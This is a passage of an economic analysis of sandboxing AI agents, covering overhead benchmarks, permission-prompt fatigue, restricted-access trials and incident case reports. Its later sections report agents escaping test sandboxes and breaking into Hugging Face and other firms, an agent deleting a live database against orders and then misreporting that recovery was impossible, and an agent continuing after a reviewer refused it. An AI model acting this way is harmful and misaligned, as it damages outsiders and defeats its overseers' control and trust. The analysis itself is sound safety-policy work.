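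The average task took 91.4 seconds with Airlock and 85.7 seconds without it, an increase of 7%. Time spent on local work, which includes running commands and handling files, rose by 33%, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds. The result is noisy because an agent may take different steps each time it does a task. Tasks that mainly used the disk finished 4% faster with Airlock, apparently because the agents happened to take fewer steps.

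Airlock can also keep an audit record that survives even if the agent later takes over the supervisor. Keeping this record added another 4% to the average task time, bringing it to 95.0 seconds. Before the agent opens a new secure connection, it waits about a quarter of a second while an outside service stores the record. The agent opened an average of 14.6 such connections per task, which accounts for nearly all the added time.

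Separating the two machines cut the bandwidth between the agent and its supervisor by 51% to 70%, compared with two programs exchanging data inside one virtual machine. The slower link still carried at least 4.1 gigabits a second, more than most internet connections can supply. In the worst file test, which saved many small changes to disk one at a time, each change took 2.5 times as long.

### One bill, line by line

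Suppose an agent works for an hour on a rented machine with four processor cores and 8 GB of memory. At assumed hourly rates of 4 cents per core and half a cent per gigabyte, the machine costs 20 cents. The agent sends the model 400,000 tokens and receives 20,000. These token counts are also assumed, but at OpenAI's listed prices for GPT-6 Sol in October 2026, they make hosting about 17% of the bill, close to the share that *TideSand* reports.

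The isolation lines use the results from *Airlock*, including the audit record. The two delays together lengthen the task by about 11%, which adds 2.2 cents of rent. The supervisor also needs a core and some memory, which came out of the agent's share in the Airlock test because both arrangements had the same total resources. A firm that instead rented an extra core and 2 GB of memory for the supervisor would pay about 5.5 cents more.

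| | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Model | $1.00 | $0.05 |
| Hosting | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Isolation overhead: longer task | $0.022 | $0.022 |
| Isolation overhead: supervisor's core and memory | $0.055 | $0.055 |
| Total | $1.277 | $0.327 |

Isolation costs 7.7 cents in both columns, which adds about 6% to the bill with Sol and 31% with Luna, the cheaper model. The estimate could be too high, because an agent that kept all its cores might slow down by less than 11%. It could also be too low, because it leaves out the added cost of using a confidential machine instead of an ordinary one. If the confidential machine slowed the task by 5%, the worst case that Abdollahi and colleagues measured, it would add another cent. A cloud provider might also charge more for a confidential machine.

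With Sandlock, 200 commands would add one second to the hour, which costs less than a hundredth of a cent.

The vendor in the earlier example charged $100 a month for an agent that cost $90 to provide. If the $90 pays for tasks like this one on Sol, it buys 75 hours of work, and Airlock would cost $5.78 a month, more than half the vendor's $10 profit. On Luna, $90 buys 360 hours, and Airlock would cost about $28, nearly three times the profit. Sandlock would cost at most about two cents a month. A competitive vendor could easily afford Sandlock, but would probably need customers willing to pay more before it adopted Airlock.

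A vendor with many agents could pay for Airlock by having the agents share machines. If sharing worked as well as it did in the TideSand test, hosting would fall from 20 cents to between 2 and 5 cents, saving more than Airlock costs. However, TideSand put its agents in containers, so one kernel flaw could expose every agent on the machine. Sharing doesn't have to weaken isolation this much. Zhang and colleagues also tested their system with microVMs, and it finished batches about two to five times as fast as with the best fixed limits that avoided failures.

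### Where the overhead stays visible

A sandbox slows only the work done on the local machine, so it adds little to the total time when an agent spends most of a task waiting for a remote model. The increase in total time is roughly the share of time spent on local work multiplied by the slowdown of that work. In the Airlock test, local work took 18% of the time and became 33% slower, which added 6% to the task time. With the same slowdown, an agent that spent 90% of its time compiling code would take 30% longer.

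As models get faster, the overhead of isolation will make up a larger share of task time. If GPT-6.1 Sol had replied in half the time, the extra 5.2 seconds of local work would have added about 10% to the average task's running time.

Heavy network traffic is one exception. Local work became 57% slower on Airlock's network tasks and 8% slower on its disk tasks. The number of connections can matter as much as the amount of data. With gVisor adding 2 to 5 milliseconds per connection, an agent that connected to 10,000 websites one after another would lose 20 to 50 seconds.

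Work on graphics processors may be another exception, but these studies don't measure it. The models in *AgenTEE* ran on an ordinary processor, and secure access to a graphics processor depends on a future hardware extension. *TideSand* leaves such work for later because moving a waiting task off a graphics processor means saving the graphics processor's memory as well. Even a small overhead could be expensive, since a 5% slowdown on a graphics processor rented for $3 an hour would cost 15 cents an hour, compared with one cent on the machine in the bill.

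Small fixed overheads add up when a firm runs thousands of agents at once. Airlock's supervisor had 1 GB of memory in the test, so a thousand agents with a supervisor each would need about a terabyte for the supervisors alone. A firm at this scale has strong reasons to prefer lighter isolation or look for ways to share supervisors, although a shared supervisor would be a single point of failure for many agents.

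### What the benchmarks leave out

These timings don't measure how well a sandbox confines an agent. Sandlock's developers also ran ten checks, such as trying to read a forbidden file or contact an unapproved address, and all ten gave the intended result. The checks show that the rules work against ordinary commands, but not what would happen if an agent found a flaw in the kernel, a case the developers exclude. The developers recommend a microVM for hostile programs from many customers on one machine.

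The earlier example described an agent that takes a million actions a year. Using a sandbox that contained eight of every ten unsafe actions instead of nine cost another $50,000 a year, about as much as 650,000 hours of Airlock's overhead. A buyer who chose a sandbox by speed would be looking at the smaller cost.

The tests also provide little evidence of how much sandboxing reduces agents' usefulness. *Airlock* doesn't assess whether the agents' answers were correct. The TideSand replays followed recorded actions, so they couldn't show an agent giving up or changing its plan after a sandbox blocked a download. None of the results include the time people spend approving an agent's actions.

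Engineering labour is also missing, and it may cost a small firm more than all the computing. Suppose an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends a 40-hour week setting up a sandbox. That $4,000 would pay for about 52,000 hours of Airlock's overhead, which is more than two and a half years of use for a firm with ten agents that each work 2,000 hours a year. If the engineer could install a lighter sandbox in a day, the firm would save $3,200 in labour, compared with about $1,540 a year in computing.

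## Lost usefulness and human labour: trials and usage data

The lighter sandboxes add almost nothing to a firm's computing bill, and even the heavier ones cost only cents an hour. Staff time and the work that a confined agent can't do probably cost more, but the evidence on both is weaker. Most figures on staff time come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the agents and want customers to leave them running for longer. Nobody seems to have properly measured the lost work.

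### Permission prompts with and without a sandbox

Without a sandbox, the usual safeguard is a person who approves each action. Claude Code could originally read files freely but needed approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic then added a sandbox and stopped requiring approval for commands that stayed inside it. In the company's own use, the number of approval prompts fell by 84%. The saving depends on Anthropic's decision to stop asking as well as on the sandbox, because a company that installed the same sandbox but kept every prompt would save no labour.

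OpenAI has published a similar snapshot of its own staff's use of Codex. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed permission to go outside it. They call the snapshot illustrative and warn that the ratio depends on the work and the settings. They don't say how many prompts the same actions would have caused without a sandbox, so their figures can't confirm Anthropic's 84%.

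Prompts waste the agent's time too. If an agent needs permission just after its user has gone home, it does nothing until morning.

Anthropic expects programmers to understand the commands they are asked to approve in Claude Code, but it does not expect this of the office workers who use Claude Cowork. Approval was never a realistic safeguard for them, so Cowork's virtual machine is always on.

### Approval fatigue

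Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows. Anthropic noticed it within weeks of launching Claude Code and reported in May 2026 that users approved about 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are harmless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it checks, and fatigue can't explain that rate. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them but only 3% of its requests to act. This difference is stronger evidence of carelessness, but it could also mean that plans contain more to disagree with.

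Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work with a coding agent. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been careless because none of their own files were at stake, although they knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic used the results to promote a replacement for prompts, so an independent replication would be valuable.

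Some prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. The paper analyses 290 reports about agents and files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information.

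People who tire of prompts often turn them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks disabled. Others write standing rules that are far too broad. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff let Codex run any command beginning with "python", and such a command can do nearly anything the user can. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to finish rather than trust. A vendor therefore shouldn't treat repeated approval as permission to stop asking.

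*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and finds that asking the reviewer about fewer actions can be safer than asking about all of them. The reviewer is simulated, but the result fits the decline among Anthropic's testers.

The hypothetical firm from earlier stopped approving actions by hand when it bought its $200,000 sandbox. Under the example's assumptions, this doubled the underlying danger. But if staff catch only 13.6% of dangerous actions, dropping their approvals lets through only about 16% more of them. The firm would then gain about $31,000 a year from the sandbox instead of $10,000, and outsiders' expected loss would be about $116,000 instead of $200,000.

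### What the saved labour is worth

Suppose a programmer costs $100 an hour and spends 15 seconds on each prompt, including the interruption. Avoiding 84 prompts a day saves 21 minutes, worth $35, or $7,700 over 220 working days. If the programmer clicks without reading and spends only three seconds on each, the saving falls to $1,540 a year. A programmer who has already turned the prompts off saves nothing. The sandbox therefore saves less labour, or none, for programmers who ignore or disable prompts, although they need it most because nothing else checks what their agents do.

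Firms can also save this labour without a sandbox, by having a second AI model review risky actions. In August 2026, Anthropic made this the default on several of its subscription plans. Its reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with testers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on real cases, in which the reviewer caught 83% of 52 actions that went further than the user wanted and blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions.

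A firm that already uses automatic review can't count avoided prompts as a benefit of sandboxing. It may still want a sandbox, because a reviewer that misses one dangerous action in six is a poor substitute for a boundary that doesn't depend on judgement. Codex combines a sandbox with automatic review. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer checked only the 720 requests to leave the sandbox. It approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found another way to continue after four of the refusals, so only three reached a person. Trębacz and colleagues warn that people can mislead the reviewer and that it doesn't check what the agent does inside the sandbox.

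Anthropic says that teams and enterprises using automatic review submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). If fewer interruptions caused the increase, reducing interruptions is worth far more than 21 minutes a day. But customers chose whether to use the feature, and busier teams may have adopted it first.

### Trials of restricted access

There appears to be no good controlled trial of how much less work a 2025 or 2026 model gets done without network access. The earlier vendor example assumed that confinement made an agent 5% less productive, and the available studies don't provide a measurement to replace that guess.

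*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, on 25 everyday tasks such as comparing products and planning trips. The agent scored 77.4% when it could search the web but its commands had no network access, and 78.4% when it could also use a browser. In a container with no browser but full network access for commands, it scored 79.0% with 50 minutes per step and 73.5% with 15 minutes. The time limit therefore affected the score more than the kind of access did. With so few tasks, differences of a point or two could easily be chance.

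The result is encouraging for light sandboxes, because Codex's default settings also combine web search with no network access for commands. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the search uses a stored index of web results instead of live pages. But every setting in the trial had some access to the web, so the trial can't show how much usefulness would be lost by removing that access completely.

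Comparing models' scores on public coding benchmarks with and without internet access would mostly measure copying rather than lost usefulness, because the answers are online. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks from public projects. In their early runs with web access, 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix, so they discarded those runs and cut off the network. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports that on a harder benchmark, one leading model retrieved the fix in 63% of the tasks it solved.

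Coding agents don't always copy answers from the web. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), they used the web in less than 1% of their tool calls, and the researchers found no cases of cheating. Copying can also be useful, such as when a library's maintainers have already published the fix a programmer needs. An agent without web access loses this benefit, though probably less often when it works on a company's private code, because outsiders haven't published answers for it.

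In Liu and Han's offline runs, agents that could contact only their model still passed most tasks. Across three agent programs, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 93% to 95% of 391 software-repair tasks and 36 to 38 of the 45 hardest. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed 87% to 89% of 400 spreadsheet tasks and 71% to 76% of 150 difficult data-analysis tasks. However, the researchers had prepared a suitable environment for each task and had dropped eight repair tasks that needed a public web service to check the result.

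Restricting an agent's tools may also reduce its success rate less than one would expect. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) compares how Claude and Codex perform with their normal tools and when they can only run code. Pass rates stayed level for both. On software-repair tasks, the restriction made Codex cheaper and Claude more expensive, partly because Claude had to write more text for each edit.

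A convincing trial would give one model private tasks with no published answers, assign network access at random and record the hours people spent helping the model. A company could run such a trial on its own backlog of work.

### The work of running a sandbox

Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new thing the agent needs to do. The work begins with access rules. At OpenAI, administrators write these rules for Codex (OpenAI, 2026). Codex must ask before contacting any web address that the administrators have neither approved nor blocked. They also list harmless commands that may run outside the sandbox, and can try different settings for different teams. NVIDIA recommends that companies ban access to sensitive files company-wide, let the agent edit freely inside the project, allow a few named exceptions and require case-by-case approval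 for everything else.

Approving an address takes careful thought because a site that offers downloads may also accept uploads. Anthropic now treats approval of an address as permission to use every service available there. Mistakes matter more once people are no longer prompted to approve individual actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that automatic approval inside a sandbox works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly.

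Someone also has to manage credentials. In the hosted version of Codex, a setup program can use secret keys and the network to install libraries. OpenAI's system then removes the keys and, by default, cuts off the network before the agent starts. This would solve the blocked download in the earlier coding example if someone knew in advance which library the agent would need. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* also tells organisations to use separate environments for users or workloads that must not share data, so a large firm may have many to maintain.

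NVIDIA warns that old code and secrets build up in a sandbox unless someone clears them out. Missing software can stop an agent. One program that Liu and Han tested tried to download a search tool on first use, which failed offline, so they installed the tool beforehand. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code fixed problems with its environment unprompted, but Codex did so inconsistently. Codex averaged only 47.2% accuracy with the same instructions as Claude Code, and the researchers also wrote a second version of the prompt.

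Somebody must then decide what to do when an agent asks for an exception. NVIDIA wants separate approval every time an action would break the sandbox's rules, which creates more prompts than OpenAI's policy of letting users approve a type of action for a whole session. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises administrators to change the sandbox's limits if too many routine actions need review. OpenAI's own administrators use logs of blocked actions to find where the rules need adjusting.

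Staff may also ask to switch the sandbox off. Trębacz and colleagues say that its limits frustrate users and that some change to a mode with no sandbox. An administrator can forbid that mode, as OpenAI does, but must then help the person whose work has stopped. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers' practices, suggests that teams agree beforehand which actions need approval and who will check the effects.

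There seem to be no published figures for how many hours all this takes. Suppose setting up the sandbox takes the 40 hours assumed earlier and maintaining it takes two hours a week. At $100 an hour, the first year costs $14,400. The time saved would cover this for a team of two programmers who read their prompts carefully, or ten who click without reading. If the whole team had already turned prompts off, there would be no time to save on them, and only the accidents prevented could justify the cost. Large teams have an advantage because they can share one set of rules.

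### What an air gap rules out

An air gap is much more restrictive than blocking an agent's commands from using the network, because the organisation also has to host the model itself. This may make the agent less useful. In Liu and Han's tests, the better of the two Qwen models they ran on their own machines passed 14 to 20 of the 45 hardest repair tasks, compared with 36 to 38 for Claude Opus 5.5. An organisation with more hardware could run a larger model, which would probably reduce the difference.

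The table assumes that the organisation hosts a capable model inside the air gap.

| Use | With an air gap | With a short list of approved addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing code whose libraries are installed | Works | Works |
| Analysing spreadsheets and other local files | Works | Works |
| Adding a new library | Works if someone copies it in | Works |
| Submitting code to an online review service | Someone must carry the file out | Works |
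| Buying from a known supplier | Impossible | Works |
| Serving customers live over the internet | Impossible | Works |
| Comparing products across the web | Impossible | Works only for the approved sites |

The uses that work with an air gap are valuable. For example, the agents that reproduced social science findings worked from supplied data and code, with web search turned off. They could still install software, but with a real air gap someone would have to provide that software in advance.

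A saved copy of the web could support some research inside an air gap, but it would soon go out of date. Huang and colleagues checked the answers from one set of completed tasks against live web pages at different times. The average score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30, as prices and availability changed. An agent using a month-old copy would probably make similar errors. The loss would be smaller for subjects that change slowly, such as history.

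Agents that connect to live services don't always need a general-purpose sandbox. Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing applications, distinguishes a personal agent with broad access to someone's computer from a shared agent that does one job through a few online tools. It argues that ordinary access policies can secure those tools. For example, a customer-service agent might be allowed to look up orders and issue refunds of up to $50. A customer could still trick it into issuing an undeserved refund, but the limit would cap the loss. This works only if the agent cannot run code or reach other systems.

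### Applying the figures to a general requirement

A law requiring sandboxes would cover many firms unlike those in these studies. The figures on prompts come from coding agents, and mostly from people who could turn the sandbox off when it interfered with their work. Firms whose work is hard to do in a sandbox are less likely to appear in this data, so the average saving under the law would probably be smaller.

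The loss of usefulness would also depend on what the law required. If agents could contact only approved addresses, most coding and file analysis could continue as long as someone maintained the list. Mandatory air gaps, which some scientists want as the default, would prevent firms from using agents for browsing, purchasing and live service. Average results from coding tasks can't be used to estimate the value of that loss.

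These data also can't show that a requirement would be worthwhile, because they measure prompts and completed tasks, not the accidents that sandboxes prevented. A regulator could learn more about the burden of a requirement by allowing exceptions and asking firms to record them. If customer-service teams needed exceptions every day and programmers almost never did, the rule would burden the customer-service teams far more.

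## Case reports: what containment failures in 2025 and 2026 cost

Past accidents are the best evidence of what agents' accidents cost. The best documented took place in laboratories, where developers were testing how well their models could attack computer systems and had removed safeguards that customers normally get. Few businesses would run an agent that way, but the developers published much more about these accidents than firms usually do about theirs.

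### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was running such tests on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the agents escaped their sandboxes and reached the internet. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, looking for material that would help them pass the tests.

Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reports that OpenAI spent 3 million hours of graphics-processor time investigating what had happened, much of it on AI models that searched over 7 billion logs. Three infrastructure experts told her that this computing was worth between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the chips, and she considers $7 million a safe guess. OpenAI may have taken the processors from its research budget instead of paying for more. In that case, the research that would have used them was delayed or lost.

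According to OpenAI's technical report, staff removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, shut 311 repositories the agents had used to exchange messages, and began rebuilding a whole cluster of machines, including its database and storage. The company called in outside lawyers and CrowdStrike, a security firm. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage, along with models derived from it. OpenAI has not published what it paid in salaries and fees, or what it had spent on the models it shut down.

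It also delayed other research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the company's latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the largest planned run stayed on hold longer and restarted on August 28, 39 days after the company linked its agents to the intrusion. Some smaller experimental runs were still waiting on September 1.

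The cost of these delays is hard to estimate. The pause may have wasted little computing if the machines it freed did other useful work, and OpenAI did continue smaller-scale training. The larger loss could be time, especially if a rival used those weeks to get ahead. OpenAI paused partly because of the intrusion and partly because it had found signs that Astra, its next model, might be able to attack well-protected systems without human help. Some of the delay therefore came from preparing for a more dangerous model, and might have been necessary even if no agent had left its sandbox. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it doesn't say how much was due to each cause.

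Other costs will continue. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any research job that runs code written by a model. It also uses AI systems to monitor its models, and estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. Applied to the earlier bill for an hour of an agent's work, that would add 20 cents with GPT-6 Sol or one cent with GPT-6 Luna, compared with 7.7 cents for isolation. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's estimate is for research, varies widely between jobs and refers to computing, not prices. But it suggests that with an expensive model, monitoring an agent can cost more than isolating it.

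Customers bear some of the burden too. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

### What Hugging Face lost

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The damage to customers seems to have been small. Schneier (2026) notes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the tests. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts.

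The main known consequence was extra work for Hugging Face's staff, who rebuilt machines, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and reported the attack to the police. Commercial AI models' safeguards against misuse made the recovery harder. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that leading models refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards blocked work involving malware. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own machines. The model went through more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, according to TechSpot.

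Tom's Hardware reports that Hugging Face waited roughly ten days after the intrusion before OpenAI told it that OpenAI's models were behind the attack. During that time, Hugging Face didn't know who had attacked it and had to plan for an attacker that might return, while OpenAI had the records that could have identified the attacker.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing and the full records of what the agents did. When The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* in late July, OpenAI had agreed to neither request, and Hugging Face wasn't suing. Delangue wanted the computing to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The $100 million is not an estimate of what the breach cost Hugging Face, which has published no such figure.

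In September, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $13 billion (Fortune, *Hugging Face goes from a scrappy startup named after an emoji*, 2026). The price suggests the breach didn't ruin the company, but nobody knows what Nvidia would have paid without it.

Other outsiders bore smaller costs. JFrog, whose software OpenAI ran inside its research environment, had to confirm and patch several flaws, though this work also protects its other customers. The agents used other people's accounts at outside services, and by July 28 OpenAI had found four affected services besides Hugging Face. Taxpayers pay for whatever time the FBI spends on the case.

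### Warnings that would have been cheap to heed

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the tests. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents in a security test. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. In early July, agents took down an internal service by overloading it, and investigators found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed the tests on July 7. The next day, agents got onto the internet again through a flaw nobody had known about.

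The containment failure led OpenAI to pause training for two weeks, delayed its largest run by much longer and lost the company computing worth millions of dollars. A longer halt in early July might have delayed the tests by a week or two. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats the missed warning signs as the main lesson of the company's report, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

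But the right alert is easy to pick out in hindsight. Suppose each halt costs $50,000 in lost work and one alert in a hundred comes before a serious breach. Halting every time would then cost $5 million per breach prevented, which would be worthwhile because it is less than Forlini's estimate for the investigation alone. If only one alert in a thousand came before a serious breach, the cost would be $50 million, and the decision would depend on the value of the delays and of the harm to outsiders. OpenAI hasn't said how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless.

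### Anthropic's four breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026. All four happened in test environments built by the same contractor, which the first report names as Irregular. The environments had an internet connection that was meant to be closed.

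In the most serious of the first three cases, the model took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. According to Anthropic's later assessment, the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another case, 15 outside systems ran harmful software that the model had published, and a security company lost credentials. In the third, the model broke into a company's online application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. No one has published the cost of any of these losses.

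The two victims Anthropic could reach in July hadn't noticed anything, so they couldn't have repaired the damage, claimed on their insurance or asked for compensation. If Anthropic hadn't searched, published figures would have shown no cost from these accidents.

Searching for these cases also cost Anthropic money. The first review covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of records that contained the fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, and Claude examined the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. Anthropic also stopped its cybersecurity tests while it added safeguards. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, and that some of that work was still on hold at the end of August.

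The contractor had set up the environment, and Anthropic had supplied the model and wrongly told it in the instructions that it had no internet access. Anthropic chose to handle the repairs as if the responsibility were its own. It now also asks outside testers to check before every test that the sandbox is closed, and to monitor the test while it runs. Testers have to pay staff to do this, though they may recover the money by charging Anthropic more.

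The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so this was not a containment failure. Better isolation could have prevented the harm only by blocking access that the testers wanted the model to have.

Anthropic also reports moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and pausing most new product features. This effort began in April, before Anthropic knew about the breaches, so it is a cost of prevention rather than a cost of the breaches. Anthropic doesn't say how much time the engineers spent on it, but if each spent two months, or about 320 hours, the labour would be worth $4.8 million at the $100 an hour assumed earlier. The work also had wider aims than sandboxing, and it largely missed the tests run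 by outside contractors, where the breaches happened.

### Accidents in ordinary work

The laboratory cases exaggerate the danger of a typical agent, because the models lacked their usual safeguards and were told to attack something. When OpenAI repeated its test with the instructions that Codex gets in normal use, the models' tendency to attack outside systems could fall to less than 1% of what it had been. Anthropic estimates that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the company's three main incidents. These are the companies' own tests, and OpenAI calls its result preliminary, but removing several layers of protection very likely made some difference.

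Accidents in ordinary use tend to be simpler. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data.

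Lemkin lost time and, for a while, believed he had lost his data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly and promised a refund. The company also paid for engineering work to separate the development database from the live one. Replit, the developer, therefore bore part of the cost, partly because Lemkin had described the accident publicly to a large audience. A lesser-known customer might have struggled to get the same attention.

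The agent had permission to change the live database, and the only safeguard was an instruction not to. The agent had no boundary to cross, so this wasn't a containment failure. A separate copy of the data would have prevented the loss at little cost.

Some accidents happen inside the area where an agent is supposed to work. In the same month, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's command-line coding agent, Gemini CLI, to move some files into a new folder. The agent failed to create the folder, carried on as if the folder existed, and destroyed the files. Gupta bore the loss, which was small because he was only experimenting. A sandbox that let the agent edit his project would have allowed the same mistake, but with a backup he could have easily restored the files.

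Both cases mainly harmed the person using the agent or the company that sold it, while much of the harm from the OpenAI and Anthropic tests was to outsiders. The argument for requiring firms to sandbox their agents when they would choose not to depends mostly on accidents that harm outsiders, and these are much harder to find in ordinary business use.

### An engineering failure or a stronger system

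Some people conclude from the laboratory cases that capable systems need much stronger isolation. According to Fortune (2026), safety advocates see an unacceptable risk in agents that can find and exploit unknown flaws in several companies' systems. Others, including Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, see the cases as engineering failures that basic precautions would have prevented.

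Anthropic's breaches fit the engineering explanation well. The models found an internet connection that somebody had left open and used simple techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The most useful precaution would have been to have somebody spend an hour checking the connection.

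The Hugging Face case also involved basic mistakes. Many research jobs shared one set of credentials, and staff let a suspicious test continue. Delangue told Forlini that constantly monitoring agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". The tests also made trouble more likely, because no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Removing the tasks that looked impossible would have cost almost nothing.

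A lack of basic precautions explains only part of what went wrong at OpenAI. The company revoked the credentials, blocked the known flaws and told the supplier, as a competent engineering team usually does after a break-in. The agents still got out within days through a previously unknown flaw. A defence that works only against known flaws becomes less valuable as models get better at finding new ones.

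Models also differ in what they do once a mistake has given them an opening. Anthropic first described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay mostly in the test setup. It changed its mind after a longer study. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it wasn't. In a simulated version of one incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. OpenAI saw a larger difference in a test with tempting targets. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

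A model can therefore become more capable and also less likely to misuse an open sandbox. This complicates the argument for stronger isolation only slightly, because simulated tests may not predict what a model does in real systems, and a 30% rate is still alarming.

Which of the two explanations is right affects how much the precautions cost and who should pay. If LeCun is right, the missing precautions were mostly cheap labour, such as checking connections and reading alerts. A developer that skipped them would be at fault under the Hand formula and should pay for the damage. Two laboratories' failure to do routine checks would be a poor reason to charge other firms for heavy sandboxes.

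If the cases show that models are becoming capable enough to escape their sandboxes, the cost is larger and recurring, because developers will have to test and strengthen isolation for each new model, pay for monitoring and sometimes delay a release. Even a careful developer would face these costs and pass some of them on to customers. It might also find that no affordable sandbox was good enough and that it shouldn't run the model with those tools.

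The evidence supports taking cheap precautions first, because they would have stopped all four of Anthropic's breaches and probably limited the damage at Hugging Face. For developers that test their most capable models on breaking into computers, it also supports several independent layers of isolation, since the agents at OpenAI defeated a sandbox that staff had just repaired. The evidence is much less relevant to an ordinary firm whose agent edits spreadsheets, because the model and the task are different, and the firm's most likely accident is closer to Lemkin's.

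### What the cases leave uncounted

A list of accidents doesn't show how often sandboxes work, because nobody reports the times a sandbox blocked an agent from reaching a forbidden address. Anthropic came slightly closer to a full count in its review, because it also looked for misuse of flaws in its own sandboxes. It found that models had used several configuration mistakes, none of which led to the compromise of an outside system. But the review doesn't include the total number of attempts the sandboxes stopped, so we can't use it to calculate what share of the risk they removed.

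Dividing Anthropic's seven harmful runs by the 481 million records it searched would also not give an accident rate, because most of those records came from other kinds of work, where the model had no instruction to attack anything. As the law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern, although they show that the danger is real.

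Nearly all the details come from the companies responsible. OpenAI was preparing to go public at the time, and both companies had reasons to present their failures as understood and under control. Outside reviewers, including the research organisation METR, had access to some of the evidence, which makes the accounts more credible. Anthropic's reversal shows that early reports can still mislead, since a reader who relied on its July account would have blamed the test setup for almost everything.

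The shortage of cost figures matters most when judging whether a precaution is worth its price. Suppose a better sandbox costs $1 million a year and removes three quarters of the chance of another accident like the one at Hugging Face. If such an accident costs only the $7 million that Forlini estimates for the investigation, the sandbox pays for itself when the yearly chance of an accident is above 19%. If delays and harm to outsiders add $100 million, the same amount Delangue requested, the sandbox pays for itself above about 1.2%. We can't tell from the published evidence which total is closer to the true cost.

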